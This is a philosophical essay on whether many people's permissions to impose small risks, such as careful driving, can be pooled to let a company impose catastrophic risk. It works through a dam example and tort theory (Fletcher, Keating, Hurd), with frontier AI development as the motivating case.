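# Whether Many People's Permissions to Impose Ordinary Risk Add Up to Permission for Catastrophic Risk

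## The argument from pooled permissions and the terms it uses

Almost everything people do puts somebody else at some risk. A person who drives to work or lights a bonfire gives other people a small chance of injury, and philosophers call this *risk imposition*, whether or not the injury ever happens. Most people accept a good deal of it. They think careful driving, for example, is permissible, meaning that it wrongs no one, even though careful drivers sometimes kill. According to the pooling argument, if millions of people each have permission to impose a small risk, they might be able to transfer those permissions to a single company, which would then be permitted to impose one very large risk. The motivating case is a company that builds frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of the day, and in doing so might kill a very large number of people who had no part in the venture.

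Suppose that a million motorists each have a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of killing someone on the road, so together they kill about 100 people a year. The same million people then buy a company, one share each, that owns a dam above a town of 10,000 where none of them lives. Each year there is a 1% chance that the dam bursts and drowns the whole town, so the expected number of deaths is also 100 a year. The figures are round and chosen to match. The motorists may drive, and the question is whether it follows that they may run the dam.

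The two cases have the same number of *expected deaths*, which is the probability of an event multiplied by the number of people it would kill. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016), a law article about government experiments that might conceivably end in disaster, uses the same calculation with other figures. It treats a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing a million people as equivalent to the certain loss of 100 lives.

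Although the expected deaths are equal, they are distributed differently. If the road deaths are independent of one another, the yearly toll will nearly always be between 70 and 130. The dam, on average, kills nobody in 99 years out of 100 and 10,000 people at once in the other. It imposes a *correlated risk*, meaning that the deaths happen together or not at all because they share one cause. The danger to each person also differs. If the motorists only ever kill one another, each has a 1 in 10,000 chance a year of being killed by another motorist. Each person in the town has a 1 in 100 chance a year of being killed by the dam, and bears that risk for the benefit of people on whom she imposes no comparable risk.

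Risks that people impose on one another in roughly equal degree and of the same kind are *reciprocal*. The dam's risk is *nonreciprocal*. The legal theorist George Fletcher built a theory of accident law on this distinction. To apply the distinction, we have to decide on the *community of risk*, the group within which to compare risks. The risks balance if the group includes only the motorists, but not if it also includes the town.

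The word "risk" is itself ambiguous. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on risk distinguishes a vague everyday sense (something bad may happen but need not) from five technical senses in wide use. *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* argues that a single number, probability times harm, does not capture everything essential about risk. If that is right, two activities with 100 expected deaths each need not be equally risky in any sense that determines what people may do.

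### The four premises

Written out, the pooling argument runs as follows:

1. Each person may impose ordinary risk on others, meaning the small chance of serious harm that comes with accepted activities such as careful driving.
2. A person may have an agent do whatever she may do herself. (She is then the *principal*, the one for whom the agent acts and from whom the agent's authority comes.)
3. When many principals have the same agent, their permissions sum in the agent's hands.
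4. The risk of frontier AI does not exceed the sum.

It would follow that a company with enough investors may build frontier AI without asking anyone else. In the dam version, the last premise is about the dam instead.

Court cases, tort theory (tort is the law of civil wrongs such as negligence) and moral philosophy all bear on the premise about ordinary risk. Hardly anyone disputes that ordinary risk is permissible, but people disagree about why, and the reason might not extend from driving to the dam. Perhaps motorists may endanger each other because each gets the same latitude in return. In that case, their permissions would not justify endangering a town that gets no such latitude. Burri (2022), in *Conceptualising morally permissible risk imposition without quantified individual risks*, raises a different problem. People often put innocent others at risk of serious harm for trivial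 benefits. On many moral theories, whether such acts are permissible depends on the size of the risk that the individual imposes. Burri wants to stop relying on individual amounts, which would make pooling difficult because permissions that don't come in amounts are hard to add together.

The premise about agents depends partly on law and partly on fact. It is uncontroversial that a person who may drive may also hire a driver. It is less clear whether a company acts for its shareholders as a hired driver acts for a passenger, and the answer depends on who actually owns and directs AI companies.

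The argument depends mostly on the premise that permissions can be summed. The evidence on that premise comes from philosophical work on groups, from the logic of permission and, more indirectly, from experiments on how people behave when many of them share a risk. One difficulty is clear without this literature, which is that the million motorists are still driving. If a permission is a yearly risk allowance of 1 in 10,000, each motorist already uses hers up on the road and has none left for the dam. If driving doesn't use up any of her permission, it is hard to say what quantity she could contribute. A defender might reply that people have a general risk allowance larger than their driving uses up. The argument could then continue, but careful driving would no longer show how large the allowance is.

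The relevant evidence on the size of the risk consists of arithmetic, estimates of AI risk, and the safety rules of other industries that can kill many people at once. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) still lists as open problems how to define criteria for acceptable risk that are "meaningfully tied to harms" and how to keep risk measurements comparable while accounting for the way risks accumulate across the whole industry. So a person who accepts everything else in the argument has no agreed figure for acceptable risk to compare with the total risk.

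### What "add up" can mean

People can say that permissions add up and have quite different things in mind.

They may mean that many people each do their own risky act. Suppose a million motorists drive, every trip is permissible, and 100 people die. Nobody transfers anything to anyone. Even so, the trips taken together are not obviously permissible just because each one is. Kahn (2023) discusses social problems that arise from many uncoordinated actions, and notes that people cause these harms and can foresee them, but that it is unclear what duties individuals have about them. Kahn thinks individuals do have duties, and have them before the harm occurs.

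A variation on this case is perhaps the closest AI ethics has come to the pooling argument. Thoma, in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, asks on whose behalf a machine such as a self-driving car makes its choices. It might act for its user, or for someone like a designer or regulator who decides how thousands of such machines behave. The answer can change what it is reasonable to do. In one of Thoma's examples, a rescue centre must choose between an accident where it will certainly save one person and another where it has a 50% chance of saving three and otherwise saves nobody. Someone who faces this choice once may reasonably take the safe option, but Thoma argues that someone who must set one policy for a hundred such emergencies should gamble, because the gamble saves 150 people on average and has less than a 0.5% chance of saving fewer than the 100 people the safe option would save.

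This result depends on the hundred emergencies being independent, as Thoma stipulates, so that good luck in some offsets bad luck in others. Under that condition, one agent who decides for many may, it seems, take risks that each of them could reasonably refuse. A defender of pooling might cite this in support, but the dam either bursts or it doesn't, so there are no good outcomes to offset a bad one.

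"Adding up" can also describe a task divided into parts, each of which somebody has permission to do. Suppose one motorist lends money for the dam, another signs the contract, and a third opens the sluice. Each act is permissible on its own, but the permissions involved are to lend money, sign a contract, and turn a wheel. Whether the whole task is permissible is a separate question, and the permission to impose ordinary risk is not relevant to it.

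The pooling argument, however, needs a single act that carries the whole risk and has a million permissions behind it. Running the dam for another year is such an act, and so is switching on an AI system that might escape its makers' control. A defender can divide the dam's 100 expected deaths among its million owners, which makes each owner's share one ten-thousandth of an expected death, exactly what she already imposes when she drives. The division is correct, but no owner carries out a separate act that causes a millionth of the flooding. Her driving imposes a 1 in 10,000 chance of a death and no further risk, and nothing she can do with the dam is like that. If the other 999,999 owners sold their shares to her tomorrow, she would have the same dam and only her own permission to keep running it. The premise about summing has to be true of a single act like this, and a defender can't establish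 it by citing the many separate acts of drivers on a busy motorway.

### Why anyone would want the argument

Cohen (2019), in *The problem of imposing risk and the procedural dimension of stakeholder management*, discusses a business-school case about Caprica Energy, a fictional company choosing between three drilling sites. The teaching note treats the case as an exercise in balancing profit against possible harm to the people nearby. Cohen asks the prior question of what gives the company the right to put those people at risk, and he answers that only their consent can justify it. He attributes the moral problem with the drilling to its "directedness". On a natural reading of that word, the dam has the same feature, since it threatens this particular town, while a motorist's risk falls on whoever happens to be on the road.

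Pooling would supply a rival answer. The company's right would come from its owners, who contributed it when they bought their shares, and the company would not have to ask the town's residents for permission.

The attraction grows with the number of people at risk, which for frontier AI may be everyone. Critics say that the developers of these systems impose *catastrophic risk*, a chance of one event that kills very many people, with human extinction as the extreme case. They argue that a system far more capable than people might end up with goals its makers never intended, and that nobody yet knows how to rule this out. The 272 experts surveyed in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gave five of 24 AI risks a more than 10% probability of catastrophe, even assuming that companies and governments took cost-effective precautions. Kayser-Bril (2026) disputes the emphasis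 in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, arguing that the industry floods public debate with potential future dangers because doing so serves its interests.

People now put Cohen's question directly to AI developers. Tristan Harris, a technology critic quoted in the Daily Maverick, complains that about six people are deciding the future of eight billion "without their consent". In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, Häggström (2025) compares a developer to a taxi driver who wants to jump a rising bridge, which would save five minutes at a 1% risk of killing everyone in the car. The driver asks his passengers, whereas Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has asked few or none of the people whose lives he may be risking.

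But Häggström also sees why consent is hard to apply at this scale. Giving each of eight billion people a veto would block every project that affects everybody, but without a veto some people bear a risk they never agreed to. He settles for democratic consent, which would require elections centred on AI risk and voters who understand it, and he finds nothing like that at present. Pooling would avoid this difficulty because it requires only the investors' consent, which a company already has.

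### The nearest thing to a defence

No author seems to have defended the whole argument. The four-step version is a reconstruction from premises found in separate literatures. Pilon (1979) probably comes closest in *Corporations and Rights*, a law-review article which argues that companies have moral rights whether or not they serve the public interest.

Pilon accepts that people may impose ordinary risk, since otherwise they could not live near each other. He also accepts the premise about agents. In his view, a company's actions are those of its people, acting under authority that traces back to the owners, and its rights are ultimately the owners' rights. He rejects the idea that people lose rights when they combine. Joint action gives them more power, but he argues that if power reduced people's rights, strong individuals would have fewer rights than weak ones.

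Pilon's account rules out pooling, although the points above seem to support it. He writes that a company's rights "cannot be more extensive than those of its owners". He adds that an owner cannot do through his company what he has no right to do by himself, which rules out reading "owners" collectively and setting the limit at the sum of what they all may do. *Corporations*, a summary of the article on a libertarian website, limits a company's rights to "all and only those rights that their owners first have", and the pooling argument would have to drop the "only". The argument needs combining to create a right, but Pilon claims only that combining takes none away.

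Pilon also sorts risky acts into three bands. People and companies may impose very low risks without notice or permission. Higher risks require a warning, which often reduces the danger because people can then avoid it. The highest risks violate the rights of others even after a warning, so the company needs the consent of the people in danger. Pilon gives no figures and says that no universal principle fixes the lines between the bands. Still, a yearly 1% chance of drowning is hard to place in the lowest band, and a warning does little for people who would have to leave their homes to avoid the danger. So although Pilon rejects a great deal of business regulation, he would probably require the dam's owners to get the town's consent, as Cohen would. Pointing out that the roads kill just as many people in expectation would not help the owners. Writing about pollution, Pilon objects to cost-benefit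 totals because averaging hides what happens to individuals, and he wants a limit on what any one person may impose on any other.

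## Court cases and tort theory on shared and one-sided risk

Judges have had to draw roughly the kind of line Pilon left open in cases where one person injured another without being careless. Fletcher (1972), in *Fairness and Utility in Tort Theory*, argued that their decisions mostly follow a single pattern, although their stated reasons vary. The pattern concerns who must pay after an accident, but a defender of pooling needs to answer the wider question of who may take the risk in the first place.

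### The reservoir, the ship and the aircraft

In *Rylands v. Fletcher*, which reached the House of Lords in 1868, water from a reservoir on Rylands's land broke through into an abandoned shaft and flooded a coal mine operated by his neighbour Fletcher (not the theorist). Rylands had to pay for the damage, even though building the reservoir was lawful and he was not legally responsible for the carelessness of his independent contractors.

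One judge held Rylands liable because water naturally causes damage if it escapes, and another because a reservoir was a "non-natural" use of the land. Fletcher found neither reason adequate, since the water in a pipe and the fire in a fireplace also cause damage if they escape. He thought it mattered that Rylands had brought a new kind of danger into mining country, one that the miners did not impose on him. On this theory, the judges would have left the victim to bear the loss if Rylands had built the same reservoir in textile country, among other people's mills and dams.

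In *Vincent v. Lake Erie Transportation Co.* (1910), a captain kept his ship tied to somebody else's dock through a two-day storm, when putting out to sea would have been foolhardy. The ship did $500 of damage to the dock. The Minnesota Supreme Court agreed that the captain had acted reasonably, and an earlier decision had recognised a captain's right to shelter at another person's dock without consent. The shipping company still had to pay. Fletcher saw the same one-way danger here as in the reservoir case. If two sailors had tied their ships to a single buoy, each would have endangered the other, and neither would owe anything for the scrapes. Fletcher admitted in a footnote that *Vincent* does not fit his theory perfectly, because shipowners and dock owners normally bargain with each other.

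Aircraft cases show the contrast most clearly. Under the rule he cites, when a plane crashes into a house, the plane's owner must pay even if nobody was careless (*strict liability*). When two planes collide, the injured party has to prove negligence. Homeowners create no risk for the aircraft above them, but pilots in the same airspace endanger one another.

Ordinary driving resembles the collision in that two careful drivers who crash owe each other nothing. A careless driver has to pay because he adds a danger beyond the one all drivers share. Fletcher thus brings negligence and strict liability under one rule, that a victim may recover for harm from a risk "greater in degree and different in order" from the risks she imposes on the defendant.

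The defendant can still avoid paying if he has an excuse, either compulsion or ignorance that he could not have avoided. A New York court excused a cab driver who jumped from his moving cab, with pedestrians nearby, to escape a gunman. The owners of the dam in the running example have neither excuse, because they know about the 1% yearly risk and nobody is forcing them to run it.

### Equal security and its rival

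Fletcher based the rule on a principle modelled on John Rawls's first principle of justice. Under this principle, everyone has a right to as much security from harm as is compatible with the same security for everyone else. People must put up with the background dangers they create for each other, but anyone harmed by an additional danger has a claim for damages.

Fletcher contrasts this with the *paradigm of reasonableness*, which he thought still dominated American courts in 1972 and under which a judge weighs costs against benefits. If a risk brings a net benefit to society, the victim bears her own loss, whether or not she endangered anybody. Suppose a streetcar company knows that its cars occasionally jump the tracks, and that preventing this would mean much higher fares. On a cost-benefit view, the occasional accident is better than the higher fares, so the company owes the victims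 nothing. Fletcher asked why the passengers should benefit at the victims' expense.

The pooling argument is weak under both approaches. Suppose a judge weighs the dam's electricity against its 100 expected deaths a year and finds that the electricity is worth more. The judge would then allow the dam, but would also have allowed it with a single owner. The million permissions make no difference, because the number of shareholders doesn't affect the comparison of harms and benefits.

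Reciprocity poses a different problem, because a careful motorist's protection from liability comes from the people she endangers. Fletcher describes the victim's own risky conduct as a kind of waiver, because by driving she gives up some of her claim to security against other drivers. A million such waivers mean that a million motorists have each accepted some danger to themselves, but none of the waivers came from the town below the dam. If they had, they might help justify the risk to the town, although the motorists accepted the dangers of traffic and not of floods.

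### Whose risks to compare

Fletcher gives three examples of communities whose members impose reciprocal risks. Keeping a pet is reciprocal across society, because most people have pets, children or friends who put their neighbours at some small risk. Driving is reciprocal among people who drive normally. Negligent driving might even be reciprocal among people who drive negligently. In every such community, he says, those who cause damage should not have to pay for it.

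This makes the theory look much too easy to satisfy. Two drunk drivers who hit each other belong to a community of drunk drivers, and two firms that store explosives on either side of the same fence belong to a community of firms that store explosives next to each other. Almost any danger is reciprocal within a small enough group, so a defender of the dam could propose a group made up of its owners.

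But that argument works only against members of the group. The rule compares the victim with the defendant, so the group has to include whoever is making the claim. The million owners may well owe each other nothing for the ordinary dangers they impose on each other. But a resident of the town who brings a claim against them doesn't impose a comparable risk on them, because she has no dam above their houses.

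The town would have more to worry about if the defender made the group larger and the kind of risk vaguer. The defender might argue that the residents and the owners all belong to modern society and all contribute to "the dangers of modern life". Fletcher has no formula to rule this out. He thinks the risks of owning a dog and owning a cat offset each other, but he is unsure about a car and a bicycle, or about one man who plays baseball in the street and another who hunts quail behind his house. He considers treating every danger as nonreciprocal for people who do not take part in the activity, but finds that we would still have to decide which risks are of the same kind, which he says takes judgment and even metaphor.

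Another problem is whether risks imposed at different times cancel out, as when a driver runs down a pedestrian who is walking to his own parked car. Charles Fried's "risk pool" theory allows them to. Fletcher also concedes that communities with clear boundaries are hard to find in a complex society, and suspects that this partly explains the appeal of weighing costs and benefits instead.

The dam is an easier case than these because the risks are so unequal. Suppose the 10,000 residents drive exactly as dangerously as the owners do, and everyone they kill is an owner. They will kill about one owner a year. Each owner then has a 1 in a million chance a year of being killed by a resident, while each resident has a 1 in 100 chance of dying because of the dam. Even if we ignore the difference between a flood and a car crash, each resident faces 10,000 times as much danger as the whole town imposes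 on any one owner.

A right to equal security concerns how much danger a person has to live with, and the dam concentrates the danger contributed by a million people on 10,000. Fletcher writes that in a community of reciprocal risk, each participant contributes as much danger as he suffers from the others. The risks here are not reciprocal in this sense, because a resident contributes a risk of 1 in 10,000 and suffers a risk of 1 in 100. A defender of pooling can again divide the dam's expected deaths among its owners, which makes each owner's share no larger than what a resident causes by driving. Everybody then seems to contribute equally, but this calculation leaves out the danger that each person suffers.

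### The "common usage" test

The nearest thing to reciprocity in current American doctrine is a test for *abnormally dangerous activities* in the Restatement of Torts, a summary of accident law that the American Law Institute writes and courts often follow. Simons, in *The Restatement (Third) of Torts and Traditional Strict Liability*, explains how the third version of the test works. An activity is abnormally dangerous if it meets two conditions:

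1. It leaves a significant risk of harm even when everybody takes reasonable care.
2. It is not in common usage.

Anyone who carries on an abnormally dangerous activity must pay for the harm it causes, even if they were careful. The second Restatement listed the activity's value to the community among the factors courts should consider. The third Restatement dropped this factor, which moves the test away from the cost-benefit weighing that Fletcher opposed.

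The drafters explain the common usage condition by reciprocity. When a large fraction of the community does something, as with driving, the risks are "imposed by the many on each other". Simons thinks the link is loose, because many pedestrians never drive and so are endangered by cars without endangering anyone that way in return. The drafters also stretch the meaning of "common". They count gas mains as common because the pipes run to most people's homes, even though only one company may supply the town. Simons asks why, if being connected to an activity is enough, a landowner next to a blasting site doesn't count as connected to the blasting.

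The condition is so broad that very few activities count as abnormally dangerous, and in some states blasting is the only one. Even the aircraft example is less secure than it was in 1972, because the drafters left open whether a plane's owner is strictly liable for damage on the ground. Simons also cites a 1973 federal appeals court decision that dams, though not a common practice, are "not unusual". So the company in the running example might escape strict liability altogether, which would be odd because the doctrine descends from *Rylands*, a case about a reservoir. The town would then have to prove that somebody had been careless.

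The gas main reasoning could also help an AI company. If most households used its products, a lawyer might argue that its activity was in common usage, even though only a handful of firms build such systems. The argument would depend on the number of customers, and the number of investors would be irrelevant, as it is for gas.

The Restatement also distinguishes people who seek out a danger from people who merely live near it. If an escaped zoo animal mauls a neighbour, the neighbour can claim without proving negligence. A visitor to the zoo has to prove negligence because he came for the benefit of seeing the animals. Shareholders in a dam are a little like the visitor, while people who happen to live below it are like the neighbour. This fits well enough with the waiver idea that people who join an enterprise can weaken their own claims against it, but not anyone else's.

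### Objections to reciprocity

Hurd (2003), in *Nonreciprocal Risk Imposition, Unjust Enrichment, and the Foundations of Tort Law*, argues that Fletcher's thesis is incoherent. She begins by asking when the wrong occurs. If it consists in taking more than one's share of risky activity, then a man who keeps an ocelot wrongs his neighbours on the day he brings it home, whether or not it later mauls a child. So the theory ought to make people pay for the risks they impose, through something like a tax, and not only for the injuries they cause. Officials would then have to compare risks as different as those of one man's pit bull and his neighbour's tractor or pond, though Hurd accepts that this is only an administrative difficulty.

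Hurd's deeper objection is conceptual. If physics is deterministic, at least for things the size of bullets and dams, every event was always either certain to happen or certain not to, so a bullet that misses by an inch was never going to hit. Risk is therefore a measure of what somebody knows, and Hurd asks whose knowledge we should use when the injurer and the victim know different things. She also sees no principled way to sort risks into kinds. Ocelots pounce from high places, so an ocelot and a heavy safe dangling over the pavement could both count as "risks from above", and their owners would then be imposing the same kind of risk on each other. Fletcher had pointed out this problem himself, and she is puzzled that he didn't give up the theory because of it.

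A defender of Fletcher could answer that this objection would also count against negligence law and safety regulation, which depend on estimates of probability too. Both rely on what a careful person with the available evidence would think, and the same standard can apply to both parties in a comparison. Some cases are hard to sort only because the two dangers are close in size. Nobody needs a theory of kinds to compare a 1 in 100 chance of death with a 1 in a million chance. The reply works for the dam, but it would be weaker where experts disagree about the probability by several orders of magnitude, because either danger could then be the larger one.

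Hurd objects on moral grounds that risk by itself does not affect anyone. Suppose a woman walks beneath a dangling safe, it doesn't fall, and she never learns it was there. Hurd thinks her life has gone no worse and nobody has wronged her, although the man who hung the safe may be *culpable*, meaning open to blame. On this view, tort law is right to impose liability only after harm occurs.

If imposing a risk wrongs no one, the dam's owners wrong nobody in 99 years out of 100. But motorists then need no special permission to impose risks, so the pooling argument has no such permissions to add up. In the year the dam bursts, the owners do wrong the people they drown, unless something justifies the harm, and a permission merely to impose risk can't justify it. They might also be culpable in all the years when the dam holds. Hurd herself allows that Fletcher's theory explains some decisions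 that other theories can't, such as the refusal of courts to excuse insane defendants. Insane people are neither blameworthy nor open to deterrence, but they do seem to create more danger than the people around them.

Slavny (2014), in *Nonreciprocity and the Moral Basis of Liability to Compensate*, asks whether fairness, standing or causation gives us a moral reason to care about nonreciprocity, and finds no compelling one. He argues that two other considerations override it: how far each party could have avoided the risk, and who benefits from the activity. *Vincent* can illustrate the point about benefits, since Simons explains the result by saying that the captain saved his own ship at the dock's expense. On that reading, it doesn't matter whether docks endanger ships.

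Fletcher's theory takes more account of avoidability than this suggests. He treats the defendant's excuses as a question about when people ought to be able to avoid a risk, and he denies recovery to a victim who carelessly endangers the defendant in return. He says less about benefits because he wants judges to disregard the activity's social value. For the dam, at least, the choice between Slavny's considerations and Fletcher's makes little difference, because the owners could drain the reservoir, the residents could avoid the danger only by abandoning their homes, and the profits go to the owners. The two approaches would diverge if the town got most of its electricity and jobs from the dam. Its residents would still impose no comparable risk on the owners, but they would no longer bear the danger purely for other people's profit.

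In *The Idea of Fairness in the Law of Enterprise Liability*, Keating (1997) argues that reciprocity suits a world of isolated accidents between individuals but fits large organisations badly. His main example is Lane, a drunken sailor who returned one night in 1963 to his Coast Guard ship, which was under repair in a floating drydock. For no known reason, he gave about twenty turns to each of three large wheels that controlled the flooding of the drydock's tanks, and the ship slid off its blocks.

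The appeals court made the government pay. Judge Friendly rejected the argument that holding it liable would prevent accidents, since a lock on the wheels would do more than any screening of sailors. He reasoned that an enterprise should bear the costs of accidents characteristic of its activities, and that drunken sailors are characteristic of shore leave. Keating argues more generally that when accidents are a predictable by-product of a large organised activity, the people who benefit from it should share the costs, whether or not the victims impose similar risks on anyone.

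The objection to Keating's principle is that it can end up placing liability on whoever has the most money. Fletcher had already complained that spreading losses makes liability depend on who the defendant is rather than on what he has done. Keating agrees that liability should depend on what the defendant has done, but thinks his principle meets that requirement because the enterprise created the risk and profited from it.

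Under his principle, the number of owners matters for a different reason than it does in the pooling argument, which is that a million owners can share a large bill. If the dam floods some fields and does $10 million of damage, each owner pays $10. This makes it easier to pay the farmers, which may be a reason to want many owners, but it has no obvious bearing on whether the company may put the farmers at risk.

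### How much equal risk

Reciprocity also leaves open how dangerous life should be. Keating's *Reasonableness and Risk* (2025) shows this with *Rylands* and the New York case *Losee v. Buchanan* (1873). In both, one party had imposed an unusual danger on the other. The court in *Rylands* restored the balance by making that party pay for the harm. The court in *Losee* required payment only for negligence, partly on the ground that the victim was now free to impose equal dangers on others. Both solutions are reciprocal, but the second encourages everyone to impose the higher level of danger.

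Drivers who keep to a speed limit of 55 miles per hour endanger each other equally, and they would also do so under a limit of 100. Keating concludes that we also have to ask whether the risk is worth taking, given why people drive and how much they need to be safe.

A defender of the pooling argument could make the town the offer from *Losee* and let the residents build their own dam above the owners' homes. If they build an identical one, each side imposes the same risk on the other, but the expected deaths double to 200 a year. The offer is even worse when a single event could kill everybody, because anyone who accepts it also endangers herself. Equal freedom to build dangerous AI systems would be reciprocal among the builders, but it could raise the chance of disaster for all of them and for people who build nothing.

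### Paying for a risk and having permission to run it

So far the town appears to have the stronger case, but only for compensation. Fletcher says explicitly that a violation of equal security does not entitle the victim to an injunction (a court order to stop) or justify criminal penalties, because society may often need to distribute risk unequally. Where an activity is useful, he wants damages to protect individuals by "taxing, but not prohibiting" it. If paying damages would put a useful business out of operation, he proposes a subsidy or a public compensation scheme so that victims still receive the money.

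Courts can separate the question of liability from the question of whether to issue an injunction. In *Boomer v. Atlantic Cement Co.* (1970), neighbours sued a cement company over air pollution. The New York Court of Appeals treated liability as a question about the parties' rights, without reference to the general welfare. Fletcher notes that the court did consider the economic effects of closing the plant when deciding whether to issue an injunction as well.

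So the town can't show that the dam must close merely by showing that its risk is nonreciprocal, and the owners can't justify running it by pointing out that careful drivers don't have to compensate each other. The cases mostly concern whether people must pay for the losses they cause, which is a separate question from whether they may impose the risk. Fletcher spares drivers from strict liability because, where everybody endangers everybody else equally, it would only replace the risk of suffering a loss with the risk of having to pay for one. This is a reason to leave losses with the people who suffer them, and it would be just as good a reason if driving were morally dubious. Argentina and Spain impose strict liability for car accidents, and people may drive there just as they may elsewhere.

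A defender needs another premise to get from liability to permission, perhaps that a company may impose any risk whose victims it is ready to compensate. A version of this idea comes up in the debate over Keating's view that strict liability responds to a "conditional wrong". On his view, the company may carry on its reasonable but dangerous activity, but it acts wrongly if it then fails to repair the harm. A critic objected that this turns damages into a price, so that ruining a neighbour's property is like ordering a meal and paying the bill.

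Keating replies that the comparison misreads him. Strict liability applies even when someone has taken every reasonable precaution, and he reads this as a sign that harming people matters morally in itself. On the critic's own view, people have a right not to be harmed by a lawful dangerous activity, and each injury violates it. *Gregory Keating's Framework for Understanding Tort Law* (Stone 2025) raises the related worry that Keating still treats the law as a means of promoting good outcomes, when it should be about dealings between one person and another. Even so, neither Keating nor the critic he answers would accept that the dam's owners may cause 10,000 drownings as long as they pay damages.

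Karhu, in *Non-Compensable Harms*, points out that compensation is impossible when the victim is dead and can only be partial for someone left permanently quadriplegic. Tort law deals with ordinary fatal accidents by compensating the victim's surviving relatives. If the dam drowns the whole town, many of those relatives will have drowned too, although some may live elsewhere.

The company would probably be unable to pay the damages. If a court set them at $5 million per death, the total would be $50 billion, or $50,000 for each of the million owners. If each owner had invested $1,000, the company would have raised $1 billion from them, which is 2% of the bill, and spent much of it on a dam that no longer exists. Shareholders are not normally liable for the rest. A public fund could make up the difference, as Fletcher suggests for useful businesses that can't afford their liabilities, but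 taxpayers would then cover most of the cost of the owners' risk.

Human extinction would eliminate even the public fund, along with the claimants and the courts, which removes Fletcher's ground for tolerating nonreciprocal risk. He called compensation a "surrogate" for the right to equal security, and he named prohibition as another way to protect people's interests. He preferred damages for useful activities because damages could protect individuals without making the community give the activity up. Where damages cannot protect anyone, the case for an injunction in advance looks much stronger. Fletcher doesn't discuss such a disaster, so this extends his reasoning, and someone who cares more about the activity's benefits could resist it. But it would be strange to read him as allowing a company to run a risk without compensation because the harm would be so large that no one could collect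 damages.

The company could instead pay residents beforehand. Hurd raised the idea of taxing risks as an objection to Fletcher, but here it would let the residents receive their money while they were still alive. If a court valued a life at $5 million and multiplied by the risk, each resident would receive $50,000 a year, and each owner would pay $500. Some residents might think that fair. Others might refuse the money and ask for the dam to be drained, but they would still face the same 1 in 100 chance of drowning as the neighbours who accepted it.

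## Moral theories of why ordinary risk is permitted

A resident who refuses the money may ask what entitled the owners to endanger her at all. Philosophers discussing this question usually begin with driving. If people have a right not to be killed, they also seem to have a right not to be put at risk of death, but then nobody would be permitted to drive, or do much else. So something must make ordinary risk permissible, and whether a million people can combine their permissions into permission to run a dam depends on what that is.

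The simplest proposal is that a risk is permissible if it is small enough. In *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, Sven Ove Hansson repeats an objection from Robert Nozick. People who believe in natural rights hold that stealing even a penny violates the owner's rights, so they have no principled way to say that imposing a small enough chance of harm violates no one's rights. Even if a motorist may impose a 1 in 10,000 chance of death because it is small, the same reason doesn't permit the dam's owners to impose their combined risk, which is not small.

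### The risk pool

Charles Fried argued in *An Anatomy of Values* (1970) that the permission rests on a trade. People often can't pursue their own ends without putting others at some risk, so he thought they would agree to let one another impose "normal" risks of death rather than ban all risky activity. Each person gains the freedom to drive, for example, and in exchange bears risks that she would have been willing to run for her own purposes.

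Perhaps the members of a pool could sometimes draw on it together. Suppose the million motorists give up driving and build a dam above their own city. Each year the dam has a 1% chance of bursting and drowning 10,000 of them, and nobody can tell in advance which streets the water would reach. Each member then has a 1 in 10,000 chance a year of drowning, the same as her earlier chance of dying on the road. If the dam is worth as much to her as her car was, it is hard to see why she would accept the risk of driving but refuse the risk of the dam, unless she particularly dreads losing 10,000 neighbours at once.

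The dam in the running example threatens a different set of people. Suppose the town's residents belong to the pool too, and each has agreed to bear a 1 in 10,000 yearly risk from everybody else combined. For 10,000 residents, that comes to one expected death a year, but the dam imposes 100. The owners can combine their permissions to impose risk however they like, but the residents never agreed to bear that much. Even if the residents faced no danger from traffic, the agreement would allow the dam at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of bursting each year. Recruiting another million shareholders wouldn't help, because new owners don't increase the risk that any resident agreed to bear.

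Nozick thought the pool was only a second-best arrangement. It would be fairer for people to pay each other for every risk they impose, but calculating and collecting the payments would cost too much. He also objected that the pool is unfair to some members, such as children. A child killed by a car has borne the pool's risks without receiving a benefit comparable to the driver's. Nozick didn't think it made the pool much fairer that every adult once ran the same risks, or that children who survive will be able to impose risks on other children.

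The dam makes this problem much worse. At a risk of 1% a year, a child born in the town has about a 1 in 6 chance of drowning before she turns 18. The chance of being killed on the roads by that age is about 1 in 550, and the children who survive can later drive too.

### Rights against risk

Hansson thinks everyone has a *prima facie* right not to be exposed to risk, meaning a right that holds unless something overrides it. He tries out several rules for when the right is overridden.

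Hansson allows a person to be exposed to a risk if the exposure is part of an equitable "social system for risk-taking" that works to her advantage. If risks were allowed whenever they brought someone a greater benefit, people could endanger one person to enrich another. But if each risk had to benefit the person exposed to it, anyone in Stockholm could stop the city's traffic by objecting that strangers' car trips are no use to her. Letting people exchange risks of the same kind would permit driving but still forbid much of modern life. For example, a woman may live beside a factory whose products she never buys, and buy from a distant factory, one of whose neighbours buys from hers. Hansson's rule covers this kind of exchange too. He requires the system to be equitable because a society could otherwise give nearly all its dangerous work to a lower class whose members were only slightly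 better off than they would be outside society.

Driving plausibly passes this test, but the dam does not, because all the danger falls on this town and few residents would think that a supply of electricity made up for it. As in the example of the factories, there would be a real exchange if the town used electricity from other dams that put other towns at similar risk. Hansson's rule requires the owners to justify exposing this particular woman to this risk, and the fact that each of them could have gone for a drive instead does not justify it.

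Like Fletcher's community of risk, Hansson's "system" has no fixed limits, so a defender could extend it to cover the whole industrial economy, which leaves almost everybody better off.

Steigleder (2012) holds in *Risk and Rights* that a developed market economy needs financial markets, even though they put bystanders at risk, but he denies that this need justifies every risk taken in them. Similarly, a society may need dams without needing a particular dam, in its present condition, above a particular town.

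Steigleder rejects reciprocity as the reason people may drive because, as Simons also noted, many pedestrians never drive. He argues instead that a driver may impose the risk because she can control it, since traffic rules make it possible in principle to drive attentively enough to avoid hitting any pedestrian who also follows them. An accident would also harm individuals rather than large numbers of people. He therefore thinks a general ban on driving would restrict her freedom too much.

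Neither feature applies to the dam. An owner with one share in a million has almost no control over whether the dam bursts, and Steigleder's general prohibition covers risks that could kill a great many people, even if those risks appear controllable. On his account, a motorist has a permission to drive in a way that makes her sufficiently certain she will kill nobody. It isn't clear that this gives her a permission to impose a 1 in 10,000 chance of death, and the permission she does have is not a quantity she could add to other people's.

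This account of driving is open to doubt. Among a million careful drivers, some are sure to kill someone, and more attention probably wouldn't have prevented every death. Steigleder calls the example controversial. If drivers can't control the risk well enough, driving also falls under his general prohibition on serious risks and is permitted only if one of the exceptions applies.

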